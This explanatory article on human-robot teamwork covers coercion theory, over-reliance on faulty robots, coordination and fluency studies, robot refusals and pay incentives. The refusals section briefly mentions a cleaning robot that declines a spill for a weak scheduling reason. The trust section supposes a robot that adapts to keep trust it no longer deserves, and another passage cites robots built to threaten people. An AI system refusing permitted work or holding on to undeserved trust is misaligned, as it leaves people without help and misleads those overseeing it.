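# Cooperation and coercion between people and robots: teamwork, incentives, sanctions and over-reliance

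## Terms and background: teams, pressure and compliance

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people and robots affect one another. Much of it concerns work. Robots pass parts to assembly workers, coach people through exercises, give directions in museums and, in some experiments, give instructions that a person carries out. A person taking instructions from a robot may follow them for reasons unrelated to whether the robot is right. The robot may seem to be in charge, pay may depend on finishing, or the boss may have said to follow it. Such reasons can help the person and the robot get a job done, but they can also lead the person to follow the robot's mistakes or stop checking for them.

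In *What If It Is Wrong*, Karli, Cao and Huang (2023) recorded one such mistake on video. Participants cooked in a mock kitchen with a robot arm that spoke the steps of a recipe and handed over the ingredients. At one step, the robot told a cook to chop sausage and add it to the pot, but handed over a mushroom. The cook picked it up, asked "What if it is wrong?", checked the recipe, and put the mushroom in the pot anyway. Nobody had threatened the cook, and the robot had no control over the hourly pay that participants received from the researchers.

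Cooperation is acting for mutual benefit. Coordination is fitting actions together, so that the robot arm sets down an ingredient when the cook has a hand free to take it. Teamwork is working in interdependent roles toward a shared goal. Two people moving a table through a doorway have to coordinate their steps, but they are a team because each needs the other to get the table through and can count on the other not to let go halfway. In the kitchen, the dish was wrong even though the coordination was fine, with the mushroom arriving and being used at the right times.

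Cooperation is an odd word to apply to a robot arm, because the arm itself gains nothing. The benefit on the robot's side goes to whoever owns or runs it. Boos, Herzog and colleagues (2022), in *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, propose that people will accept robots only if they see a benefit in return, either to themselves or to others in their society.

### Offers, threats and coercion

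An incentive is a gain or loss attached in advance to what a person does, such as the two extra dollars a restaurant pays its cook for every dish finished on the robot's schedule. A sanction is a loss imposed for an error, a refusal or a broken rule, such as docking an hour's pay from a cook who ignored the robot. Coercion is getting someone to act by threatening them with a loss if they refuse. The restaurant coerces the cook if it announces that anyone who ignores the robot will be fired, and the cook obeys the robot to keep the job.

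Most modern discussion of coercion goes back to a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, Nozick held that A coerces B when A aims to keep B from doing something, credibly announces a consequence that would make doing it the worse choice, and B holds back partly to avoid that consequence. On this account, a threat is coercive only if it works. If a restaurant threatens to fire a cook for refusing an instruction, and the cook refuses anyway and loses the job, the restaurant has not coerced the cook. Some philosophers disagree and look only at what the threatening party does.

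Threats and offers are hard to tell apart because both have the form "I will do this if, and only if, you do that." The usual test compares the outcome the person likes less with a baseline, the situation the person would have been in without the proposal. If that outcome is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. "Your money or your life" is a threat because the victim would normally have kept both. A travel agent selling a package holiday makes an offer, because a customer who declines is no worse off than before. By this test, "follow the robot and earn a bonus, or take your usual wage" is an offer, and "follow the robot or lose part of your usual wage" is a threat. A scheme with both a bonus for following and a deduction for refusing, which philosophers call a "throffer", is also a threat, because anyone who refuses earns less than the usual wage.

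Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline it is compared with. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes a statistical baseline, which is what normally happens, from a moral one, which is what ought to happen. In an example from Nozick, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but clearly a threat compared with what the slave is owed. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and critics have objected that this relies too much on preference.

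The same problem arises in milder form at work. A bonus for following the robot starts out as an offer, but after everyone has collected it for a year, it is part of normal pay and withdrawing it looks like a penalty. A moral baseline doesn't settle much either. Kiener reports that philosophers who define coercion as wrongful consider "fulfil your duties or I will fire you" legitimate and therefore not coercive. On their view, whether "follow the robot or I will fire you" is coercive depends on whether following the robot is a proper duty, which is in doubt when the robot is wrong. Other philosophers keep morality out of the definition and count a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" as both coercive and justified. The definition of coercion given above also leaves morality out.

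Philosophers also dispute whether offers can coerce. In *Coercive wage offers*, Zimmerman (1981) discusses a worker who must choose between a low-paid job and starving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with an employer who offers a pittance to someone destitute on an island. The offer is coercive if the employer also prevents boats from being built. One could reply that preventing the boats is coercive and the wage is merely exploitative. Either way, it matters whether the person has somewhere else to go. A student who can walk out of a laboratory is under much less pressure than a warehouse worker with rent due, even if the robot says the same words to both.

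### Where the pressure comes from

Pressure to follow a robot can come from the robot itself, from the pay scheme, or from the employer or experimenter behind the robot. In the mock kitchen, the robot's voice gave the orders, the hourly fee was the same for any dish, and the experimenter waited behind a divider. Participants could not see the experimenter but still knew they were in a study, a problem many HRI experiments share. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person even decides what the seemingly autonomous robot does next.

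According to Kiener, almost all theorists assume that only a person or a group can coerce. On that assumption, a robot that announces a fine is delivering someone else's threat. People may still respond differently when the announcement comes from a machine, which experiments can test.

The social psychologists French and Raven made a finer classification, naming five bases of power. *Power in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hou, Cheon and Jung, 2024) sorts robot studies by these bases. Power here can mean control over outcomes that another person values, so it can exist even when that person resists. Reward power is control over what people gain, as when a robot in an experiment hands participants a gift or money. Coercive power is the ability to punish people who do not obey, and researchers have built robots that scold, blame and threaten. Legitimate power comes with a position in a social structure.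 An evacuation guide has it, as does a robot that an experimenter introduces as the teacher.

The remaining two bases of power depend more on the individual than on their position. Expert power comes from having skill or knowledge, or appearing to have it. In one of the studies Hou and colleagues discuss, a male voice made a robot seem more knowledgeable and made people more likely to take its advice. Referent power comes from being liked or admired. In the same study, a robot with a short chin was more likeable because it seemed more sociable.

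Authority is a role or control over resources that gives one party a claim to direct another. Legitimacy is people's acceptance that this authority over them is proper. A robot can be given a position of authority that people don't accept as proper, and researchers run experiments to find out what leads people to accept it.

Of the five bases, only expert power bears directly on whether the robot is right. A knowledgeable adviser is more likely to be correct, so deferring to one is often sensible. A bonus, a scolding, a job title or a pleasant face is no evidence that the robot is right. The bases also tend to occur together. Karli and colleagues note that their supervisor robot seemed expert at the task while their subordinate robot described itself as still learning, so a cook who used the mushroom may have been obeying a superior or trusting a specialist. An employer can add reward and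 coercive power to either by making wages depend on following the robot's instructions.

### Compliance, reliance and over-reliance

Compliance means doing what a robot or automated aid asks, recommends or signals. Reliance means leaving a task or a check to the automation. For example, a cook complies by adding what the robot hands over, and starts to rely on the robot when he stops reading the recipe because the robot has always been right.

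Older human-factors research uses "compliance" and "reliance" more narrowly. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is taking no precautions while it is silent. It makes sense to comply more when a larger share of alarms are genuine, and to rely more when silence more often means that nothing is wrong. A smoke detector that often goes off when someone makes toast may deserve little compliance but a lot of reliance, if it rarely misses a fire.

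Over-reliance is relying on automation more than its accuracy in the situation justifies. Research on on-screen AI advice often uses a simpler test. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. This test is easy to score, but it is somewhat harsh on a person who accepts a wrong answer they cannot check from an adviser that is right 99 times in 100. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, called roughly the same pair misuse and disuse, and cautioned that reliance is often a matter of degree.

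Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information from other sources. It leads to errors of commission, such as adding the mushroom even though the recipe is in plain view, and errors of omission, such as failing to notice an ingredient that the robot didn't bring.

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a machine and how well it performs, or, in the terms of Wischnewski and colleagues (2023), between perceived and actual trustworthiness. Trust matters because, as Lee and See argue, it guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully. But trust is an attitude, and a person under pressure can comply with a machine without trusting it. The cook who asked "What if it is wrong?" rightly had doubts before using the mushroom but used it anyway, so better calibration alone would not have kept it out of the dish.

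Whether a person was mistaken to follow a robot depends partly on whether the robot was right. The robot can be right or wrong, and the person can follow or override it, which gives four cases. An override is a person's decision to act against an automated recommendation. The labels below come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of on-screen AI advice.

| | Person follows | Person refuses |
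|---|---|---|
| Robot right | Correct adherence: the recipe calls for sausage, the robot brings sausage, the cook uses it | Detrimental override: the cook leaves out the sausage |
| Robot wrong | Detrimental adherence: the robot brings a mushroom, the cook uses it | Corrective override: the cook leaves out the mushroom |

Inappropriate compliance covers the cases in the lower-left cell where the person noticed the error or could have noticed it. The cook's case counts because the recipe is on a monitor beside the robot, so the cook could have noticed the error.

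The on-screen study shows why all four cells need counting. Its AI advice was correct in 75% of trials. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Richer displays, which added explanations and a breakdown of the advice, raised the share of appropriate decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%. The share rose because participants became more willing to follow advice that was usually correct, not because their judgment improved. They followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) but caught incorrect advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%).

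A bonus or an order to obey could do the same. If an aid is right three times in four, pushing people to always follow it helps when both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. It stops helping once following bad advice does more than three times as much harm as refusing good advice, and following bad advice is often the more harmful mistake. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gives the example of community health workers, in which a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and colleagues, but may give the wrong dose if she acts on an incorrect one.

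Agreeing with a machine is also poor evidence of relying on it, because the person might have made the same choice unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore uses a method that records the person's answer before the advice appears. It defines over-reliance as abandoning a correct first answer for incorrect advice, which excludes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures that also start from the person's first answer. The switch fraction is how often people change that answer to adopt the advice. Weight of advice is how far they move toward the advice on a continuous scale, so someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway. Reliance is harder to measure with physical robots because people rarely record a first answer before the robot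 acts, as when a robot hands a cook a mushroom.

### The compliance-reactance framework

People also fail to do what a robot asks for ordinary reasons, such as not hearing it. Boos and colleagues divide a person's response to a robot's cue (a sound, a movement or a sentence) into three steps: perceiving the cue, understanding it as the sender meant it, and selecting an action. Only someone who has perceived and understood the cue can comply or show reactance, which is resistance provoked by a felt threat to one's freedom to choose. Someone who steps out of a robot's way by chance has therefore not complied.

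The share of people who comply with a robot's cue is the share who perceive it, times the share of those who understand it, times the share of those who then go along. Boos and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that tries to go first through a narrow passage. In a laboratory experiment, 97% of people perceived the cue and all of those understood it. In a separate survey, 24% of respondents said they would give way when the robot's task was about as urgent as their own, and 73% when it was slightly more urgent. Overall compliance would therefore be about 23% and 71%, though these figures combine two different studies and so illustrate the method rather than measure any one group. Since almost everyone in the experiment perceived and understood the cue, a louder beep would do almost nothing to raise compliance here, but giving a reason for the request might raise it a lot.

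Reactance is harder to observe. A person may deliberately do the opposite of what the robot asked, or may only feel anger and have negative thoughts. People can also decline a request without reactance. Boos and colleagues therefore recommend interviewing people where possible. For field data, they suggest assuming that about half of people who neither notice nor understand a cue will act in line with it anyway. That assumption is reasonable for a doorway with two options, but would be odd for a decision about mushrooms.

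They also adopt a test from research on clinical reminders. There is compliance if people take a necessary action more often with the warning system than without it, or

P(action | necessary, system) > P(action | necessary, no system),

and reactance if they take it less often. Comparing with a no-robot baseline is a good habit. The formula assumes, however, that the action is necessary, in other words that the robot is right. To measure the harm done by a wrong robot one has to make the same comparison for actions that are unnecessary or mistaken: how often do cooks put a mushroom in a sausage dish when no robot hands them one?

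The model has two other limits that matter when sanctions are involved. Boos and colleagues assume that people are free to refuse, and they read high compliance as a sign that people accept the robot. If refusal costs a day's pay, high compliance may show only that people need the money. They also exclude reliance, because it is a response to the absence of a cue. Their three steps can describe the cook who hears the instruction, understands it and adds the mushroom, but not the cook who has stopped reading the recipe.

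## How people and robots coordinate, and how researchers measure it

A joint task consists of many exchanges in which a robot gives a cue and a person responds, and a mistake in one exchange disrupts the next. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) used a simple task in which a person places screws in three holes on a workbench and an industrial robot arm, named Abbie, drills each screw.

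### One assembly task, step by step

The two partners first need the same goal, which here is to have all three screws drilled. People differed in how they wanted to do this. Some wanted to place all the screws from right to left and then have the robot, Abbie, drill them in that order. Others wanted Abbie to drill each screw before they placed the next. Abbie has to infer which plan the person has in mind, because it can't tell from three empty holes. If it guesses wrong, it may wait for the third screw while the person waits for it to drill the first.

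The roles at this bench are fixed, but in a workshop with several people and robots, somebody has to decide who does what, which requires estimates of how long each worker needs for each job. *An Integrated Dynamic Method for Allocating Roles and Planning Tasks* (2021) uses an optimiser to decide. In a simulated job with ten actions and four workers, the optimiser gave nine actions to the fastest worker available (or one tied for fastest) and the tenth to a worker one second slower. It had all the times in advance, but real people speed up with practice, and a robot that always gives someone their best job never learns what else they could do well. *Human-Robot Team Coordination with Dynamic and Latent Human Task Proficiencies* (2020) tested this problem with 90 people. Teams were more efficient and more fluent when scheduling consistently took variety of tasks into account than when it was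 short-sighted.

Once work begins, each partner has to predict the other's next action. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) say in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* that joint activity depends on this. Abbie's software keeps a table of probabilities for what the person will do next, given the state of the bench and the robot's own move. People, who have no such table, stop and watch the robot when they can't tell what it is about to do. Nikolaidis and Shah saw several such pauses.

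Signals make prediction easier. Participants wore a motion-capture glove so that the system could recognise their actions. Abbie's movement toward a hole is also a signal, though a late one. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015), software sent each worker a text message saying when to start or finish a job, and the worker sent back an acknowledgement. Signals fail when the receiver misses or misreads them. If the system took a hand resting near a hole as a sign that the person had finished, the drill would arrive while their fingers were still there.

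In the place-and-drill job, the person moves their hand away from a hole so the robot can bring in the drill, rather than passing the robot an object. The robot has to judge whether the hand has left for good, since coming in too early is dangerous and coming in too late wastes time. A robot that passes objects must also pick the right one, which the mock-kitchen robot failed to do.

Finally, suppose the person drops a screw and leaves the second hole empty. The robot has to detect that the bench is not in the state it expected, then tell the person or change its plan. If it doesn't detect the problem, it drills an empty hole. If it does but merely stops, the person doesn't know why. When the robot makes the mistake, the person needs a way to interrupt it. According to Gombolay and colleagues, most teams at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest set in a mock disaster, had a supervisor approve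 a few of the robot's actions at a time. Teams went back to manual control when the robot's autonomy failed.

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) summarize what a robot needs for such work as observability, predictability and directability. A robot is observable if its partner can see its status and intentions, for instance that Abbie is waiting for a screw and has not broken down. It is predictable if its partner can rely on its next move when planning their own. Directability means the partners can steer each other. For example, the person can say "skip that hole", and Abbie can ask for the next screw.

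The earlier work *How to make automated systems team players* listed only observability and directability as requirements. It also argued that many joint systems perform adequately only because people adapt to machines that neither communicate nor cooperate.

These properties have different effects on whether people follow a robot that is wrong. Observability helps a person spot the mistake, and directability lets them do something about it. Without directability, someone who sees the mistake can only go along or walk away. Predictability can make people more likely to follow a mistaken robot, because they have good reason to stop checking one that has drilled the right hole fifty times in a row.

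### How much of the schedule people hand over

Dividing the work is the step where a person can give up the most control. Gombolay and colleagues tested how much of that control people wanted to keep. The 24 participants, mostly students and young professionals, each led a team of three that assembled a Lego model. A wheeled PR2 robot was co-leader, and an experimenter played a human assistant. The model came in eight kits, and the team had to fetch and inspect each kit and then build it, which made 16 subtasks. The robot could only fetch kits, and it took two minutes each time, longer than the average person. Two workers could not use the same station at once, and the team had ten minutes to finish each kit after starting to fetch it.

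Every participant worked under three arrangements, in an order that varied from person to person. In one, the robot assigned all the work. In another, the participant chose their own subtasks and the robot divided up the rest. In the third, the participant assigned everything. The robot decided the order of the subtasks in all three, even when the participant assigned all the work.

| Who assigned the work | Average planning time | Average assembly time | Sum |
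|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |
| Shared | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |

Planning accounted for 285 seconds of the robot's 347-second advantage over the participant. The comparison is a little unfair, because people planned for the whole team only once, on paper, while the robot used a scheduling program. People would probably get faster with practice. But the robot's plans were also better, and saved about a minute of assembly.

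Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the work, and least willing when they had to assign it all themselves. The researchers had expected people to like the shared arrangement best. One participant who liked the robot's scheduling said that planning for three workers "was a headache for me". Another objected that "there is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Some wanted the robot to assign the tasks but a person to be able to override it when bored or overwhelmed.

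People were also poor at dividing work with a robot. They gave themselves 11 to 12% more work than the robot would have given them, and tended to have it fetch kits for them rather than for the assistant. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how long their own work takes and overestimate how long others need.

In a second experiment, the robot was replaced by a human co-leader who fetched at the same slow pace and pretended to schedule with pen and paper, while an experimenter ran the same scheduling program out of sight. Participants felt that the human liked, appreciated and understood them more than the robot did. In the shared arrangement, they also took on about 11% less work than the program would have given them. Yet on 16 of 21 questions, extra authority improved participants' opinion of the robot more than their opinion of the human.

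Gombolay and colleagues conclude that designers should give robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. The robot's schedules were close to optimal, so it made sense to hand over the planning, and no one's livelihood depended on the 90-minute session. As the researchers acknowledge, factory workers who expect to take orders from a robot for years may feel differently. The researchers also never gave the robot a bad schedule, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who had happily given up the planning would notice one, or take the planning back.

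### Swapping roles with the robot

Gombolay's robot had data on how long each person took but not on how they liked to work. Nikolaidis and Shah tried to teach the robot Abbie people's preferences through cross-training, a method human teams already use, in which teammates swap roles to learn each other's jobs.

Abbie's software models the job as a Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions when their results are uncertain. Each state *s* records which holes are empty, filled or drilled, and each *a* is an action the robot can take. A table T(s, a, s′) holds the probability that the bench moves from state s to state s′ when the robot takes action a. The uncertainty comes from the person's next move, so T is in effect a prediction of what the person will do. A second table, R(s, a), scores each robot action in each state. The robot follows the plan with the highest expected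 total score.

Training took place in a virtual workshop and alternated two kinds of round. In the forward round, the person placed screws and the robot drilled. The software counted what the person did and updated T. In the rotation round they swapped, and the person drilled while the robot placed. Each time the person chose a drilling action a in state s, the software raised its score by a constant r:

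R(s, a) ← R(s, a) + r.

The robot used one round to learn what the person was likely to do and the other to learn what the person wanted it to do.

A comparison group always placed screws and rated each of the robot's drilling actions good, neutral or bad. Many robots learn from human ratings like these. In both groups, the robot started with a plan that clearly differed from the one the person preferred. After training, participants marked what they thought the robot should do at each stage. The robot's plan matched 96% of these choices in the cross-training group and 75% in the rating group.

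Nikolaidis and Shah also measured how uncertain the robot remained about the person's next move, using the entropy rate:

H = −Σₛ μ(s) Σₛ′ T(s, π(s), s′) log T(s, π(s), s′).

Here π(s) is the robot's action in state s and μ(s) is how often that state comes up. With logarithms to base 2, two equally likely next moves give an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a 90–10 split gives about 0.47 bits. Among the 28 people who kept the same preference throughout, uncertainty fell significantly more with cross-training.

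Everyone then did the job with the real arm. The timing comparison covers only the 20 people who preferred to place the next screw while Abbie drilled the last one, because other strategies involve more waiting by design. The person and the robot moved at the same time for an average of 5.44 seconds after cross-training and 3.18 seconds after rating. People waited 7.19 seconds after cross-training, 29% less than the 10.17 seconds after rating. (The paper reports 41% less, but 41% is how much longer the rating group waited.) Across all participants, the cross-trained group also trusted Abbie more "to do the right thing at the right time", at 3.84 against 2.82 on a five-point scale.

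It is less clear that swapping roles caused the improvement. A person who takes over the drill shows the robot exactly what to do, while a rating of "bad" only tells it what not to do. The cross-trained robots may have done better because they had better information. A third group that demonstrated the drilling without alternating roles would help test this.

The "right thing" in this experiment was also whatever the person preferred. Cross-training taught the robot to follow those preferences, and people trusted it more when it did. Following them makes work smoother, but it gives no reason to think the robot would be right when it and the person disagree.

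### Fluency by the stopwatch

Fluency is how well partners' actions mesh in time. Researchers commonly use four measures of it, usually expressed as shares of total task time. Human idle time and robot idle time are the time each partner spends not working. Concurrent activity is the time both spend working at once. Functional delay is the time between one partner finishing an action and the other starting the action that follows from it. This delay is negative if the second action starts before the first ends.

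Here is an invented timeline for the place-and-drill job, lasting 50 seconds.

| Screw | Person places it | Robot drills it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0–8 s | 10–20 s |
| Second | 12–20 s | 22–32 s |
| Third | 28–36 s | 40–50 s |

- **Human idle time:** the person works for 24 seconds and is idle for 26, or 52%.
- **Robot idle time:** the robot works for 30 seconds and is idle for 20, or 40%.
- **Concurrent activity:** both work from 12 to 20 seconds and from 28 to 32, which makes 12 seconds, or 24%.
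- **Functional delay:** the screws wait 2, 2 and 4 seconds for the drill, which makes 8 seconds, or 16%.

If the robot started on the third screw immediately, the job would take 46 seconds. Functional delay would fall to 4 seconds (about 9%) and human idle time to 22 seconds (about 48%). The person would still be idle for the last ten seconds because of the job itself, which has no screws left to place by then.

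The measures can also mislead. A robot that drilled more slowly would be idle for less of the time without being more useful. When people watched videos of a simulated person and robot taking turns, their sense of fluency tracked human idle time and functional delay, but not robot idle time or concurrent activity. People seem to mind a person waiting more than a robot waiting.

None of the four measures depends on whether the work is correct, so the timeline above would give the same figures if all three screws were the wrong size.

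Researchers also measure fluency by questionnaire. The HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) checks Hoffman's widely used questionnaire against standard criteria. It meets the criteria for reporting reliability and some test of validity, but its factor structure was not tested, which would involve checking whether answers to questions meant to measure the same thing are correlated.

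### What each kind of study can show

Gombolay's Lego team and Abbie's workbench are laboratory tasks. In a laboratory, researchers can change who assigns the work and keep everything else the same, so that they can trace a difference in the results to that change. They can also deliberately make a robot err without ruining anyone's product. But the sessions are short, and most participants lose nothing if the Lego model comes out badly.

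In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden operator controls the robot, so researchers can test abilities that robots don't have yet. They can study how people respond to a robot that understands everything they say, though this doesn't show that anyone could build one. A skilled operator also quietly resolves misunderstandings that a real robot would get stuck on. Gombolay's study reversed the arrangement by using hidden software behind a human co-leader.

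"Simulation" covers two different methods. In the first, the people are simulated too. The role-allocation study with four workers, for example, represented them as numbers in a program. Such a test can show that a method produces sensible plans, but it gives little evidence of whether people would follow them, and the paper calls for real experiments. In the second, real people work with a robot on a screen. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study firefighting. Participants made real choices, but without the heat, noise and danger of a fire.

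Field trials test robots where people would use them, and reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a laboratory task. In trials of camera drones for wilderness rescue, which Gombolay and colleagues describe, searchers could not see targets clearly in the video, and the display did not show them clearly how the search was progressing. But weather, terrain and people vary between field trials, so it is hard to tell what caused a result.

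All of these methods make it hard to study how pressure affects people who work with a faulty robot. Researchers can use a faulty robot in a laboratory, but they can apply only mild pressure there, such as a bonus of a few dollars. Workers face real pressure in their jobs, but employers will rarely let researchers sabotage a robot.

### Robots that refuse a request

In a team that coordinates well, people and robots make requests of each other and sometimes should refuse them. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives examples of refusal. A robot guide dog should not obey "go" when the road is unsafe. A nurse robot asked for a glass of water should instead attend to another patient who shows signs of cardiac arrest. A cleaning robot might refuse to mop up a spill because another robot is scheduled to clean that floor, which is a much weaker reason.

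Webb and colleagues tested how a robot's refusal to help affects people's trust in it. In their on-screen game, 38 people searched a burning building alongside a robot. They could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot refused for 30 seconds to help with a fire that needed both of them, because it was helping someone else out of the building, which the player could not see. Half the players read only "I'm busy," while the other half read that the robot couldn't come because it first had to help someone evacuate.

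Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game. Average trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 after the refusal without an explanation and from 7.95 to 4.74 after the refusal with one, so the explanation did little to reduce the initial drop. It did help trust recover later. By the end, average trust was 7.89 in the group that got an explanation and 6.21 in the other group.

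The two messages differed in politeness as well as explanation, since "I'm busy" is rather rude. A polite refusal with no reason would have made a better comparison. The players also could not check the robot's explanation, so a false excuse in the same words would presumably have restored just as much trust. The recovery in trust therefore does not show that people had become better at judging when to trust the robot.

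A robot can also offer an alternative when it refuses. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark with the same title as the firefighting study, describes a supervisor who asks a robot to lift a crate that exceeds the robot's rated capacity. The robot can lift it anyway, refuse and express worry that someone might get hurt, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. People rate each response on safety, trust, blame and other measures. Offering the dolly is attractive for coordination because the crate still gets moved.

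Team leaders may not welcome any refusal. Purdue University's *New Paper on Leaders' Trust in HAT Presented at CHI 2026* (2026) describes a study by Chung and Yang in which a human leader directed one person and two artificial agents in moving blocks. Some agents had low ability and others low integrity. Leaders' trust in the human subordinate stayed stable, but their trust in the agents fell in both cases, more sharply when integrity was low. Leaders gave people a baseline of trust because people can adapt, but judged agents mainly on efficiency and obedience.

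Together, the two studies suggest that a robot's justified refusal looks like indifference to the team when people can't see the reason for it. Leaders seem to punish apparent indifference more than incompetence, so a designer who wanted to keep them happy would be tempted to build a robot that always obeys, even when the crate is too heavy.

### Why trust, behaviour and output disagree

The firefighting study measured trust with running ratings and with a 20-question questionnaire that players filled in before and after the game, and the two measures give different impressions. Questionnaire scores fell by 6.35 points in the group without an explanation and by 5.79 in the group with one. Webb and colleagues point out that only the first drop was statistically significant, but the drops are almost the same size, so the questionnaire is weak evidence that explaining helped. One likely reason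 for the mismatch is that players used the running ratings to report how much they trusted the robot at that moment, while the questionnaire covered many qualities, some of which the refusal may not have affected.

People's answers can also differ from their behaviour. The two groups that trained with Abbie reported similar comfort working close to the arm, yet some people in the rating group stood back while it moved. They may not have noticed, or may not have wanted to admit they were nervous. Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust, because people sometimes have no choice. Players in the firefighting game had to use the robot for some fires whether or not they trusted it, just as employees may have to use the robot their company bought.

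A team's output may not reflect how much people trust the robot or how satisfied they are. Low trust can contribute to good work if it leads a wary person to double-check everything the robot does. Efficient workers are not always content, either. Gombolay and colleagues expected people to be happier when they spent less time idle, but found almost no relationship between the two (a correlation of 0.125, not statistically significant).

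Measures sometimes disagree because they describe different people. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 86 papers on human-AI teams, a field that is wider than human-robot teamwork and includes chatbots and clinical software. In these papers, "trust" can mean one person's reliance on the AI, confidence among the human teammates, or confidence in the institution that runs the system. "Performance" can refer to a person, a group or an organisation. Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. If only the leader sees a robot's recommendation, the other team members may be trusting the leader rather than the robot.

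*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes tracking trust through people's behaviour during a mission and adapting the robot so that trust stays high enough for the team to function. Tracking trust this way would catch changes that a questionnaire at the end misses. But a robot that adapts to keep people's trust could also keep trust it no longer deserves, so the system would need a separate check on the robot's performance.

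### Teammate or tool

Researchers disagree about whether to call any of these machines a teammate. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, thinks the word is inaccurate and leads to bad design. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), he wants designers to build "supertools", powerful appliances that stay under human control. He argues that calling a machine a teammate suggests shared goals and agency, which blurs who is responsible when something goes wrong. It also tempts designers to make machines imitate human sociability, and may encourage people either to defer to the machine too readily or to reject it without consideration.

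Others think the word "tool" leaves out too much. Johnson and colleagues want robots to behave less like remote-controlled tools and less like machines that work alone. A designer who expects the person and the robot to depend on each other will build in ways for each to see and steer what the other is doing. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) compares an AI system to a working dog, which is more than a tool because it acts on its own and sometimes surprises its handler, who has to know it well. But the handler gives the orders and bears the responsibility, which answers part of Shneiderman's objection. The same work also describes a risk of the comparison, which is that handlers may grow attached to a machine and give it moral weight it doesn't have.

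Researchers use the word "team" loosely. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experiments on human-AI teams, most of them games or simulations on a screen. In the largest group, 18 experiments, an AI made a suggestion and a person made the final decision. The person could have done the whole task alone, and Hughes and Habli find it hard to say how such an AI is more than a tool. If a teammate must have unique abilities and people must see it as a teammate, 25 of the 54 experiments no longer qualify. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) discusses the argument that real teams also have a history and last for more than one interaction. Few laboratory robots would meet that standard.

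Gombolay and colleagues noticed that, with the same hardware, their robot could be seen as something like a supervisor when it assigned all the work, a teammate when it shared the job, and a tool when the participant decided.

Much of the dispute over whether a robot is a teammate or a tool disappears if we separate how much the person and the robot depend on each other's work from who is responsible for the result. Abbie is a teammate in that the person needs the drilling and the robot needs the screws, but it is a tool in that nobody can hold a robot arm responsible for a bad joint. Shneiderman plausibly worries that the word "teammate" makes people more likely to follow a machine that is wrong. Researchers could test this by introducing the same faulty robot to some people as a teammate and to others as a tool. Chung and Yang's findings give a small reason to doubt that the word has much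 effect, since leaders who had agents on their team still judged them on efficiency and obedience, much as one would judge a tool.

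## Pay and conflicting goals in joint work with robots

Two partners can depend on each other's work and still have different goals. Nikolaidis and Shah's robot and its human partner had the same goal, three drilled screws, but in a real workplace pay can put a person's interests at odds with the robot's performance. *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments* (Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car factory where a person assembles body parts and a robot welds them together. If the year-end bonus depends on the factory's total output, a faster robot makes the bonus more likely. If managers judge each worker separately, the same increase in the robot's speed can make the person look slow and the bonus less likely.

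### When a robot's score changes a person's odds

Dreyfuss and colleagues analysed two experiments with a physical robot arm, each with 60 people, almost all students. The robot's score counted against the person in the first experiment and in the person's favour in the second. Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues had already reported the first experiment in *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*.

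The task was dull. The person and the robot each received their own strings of 20 characters, counted the Gs, and placed a block in one of three bins to give the answer. A correct answer earned a point, and a wrong one locked the person's submit button for ten seconds. Each person worked for ten rounds of two minutes. The robot never made a mistake, but its speed varied at random from round to round, so its forecast score could be anything from 5 to 45. People saw the forecast before they started. Each round had a prize of between 10 cents and just under $4, and the person's chance of winning it, p, depended on both scores. When the robot's score counted against the person, the formula was

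p = (human score − robot score + 50)/100,

and when it counted in the person's favour,

p = (human score + robot score)/100.

Suppose the person scores 20 and the robot scores 40. The chance of winning is (20 − 40 + 50)/100, or 30%, under the first formula and (20 + 40)/100, or 60%, under the second. If the robot scores 10 instead, the chances are 60% and 30%. In all four cases, one more point for the person adds one percentage point to the chance of winning, which is worth two cents when the prize is $2. Someone who cared only about money and effort would therefore work equally hard whatever the robot did.

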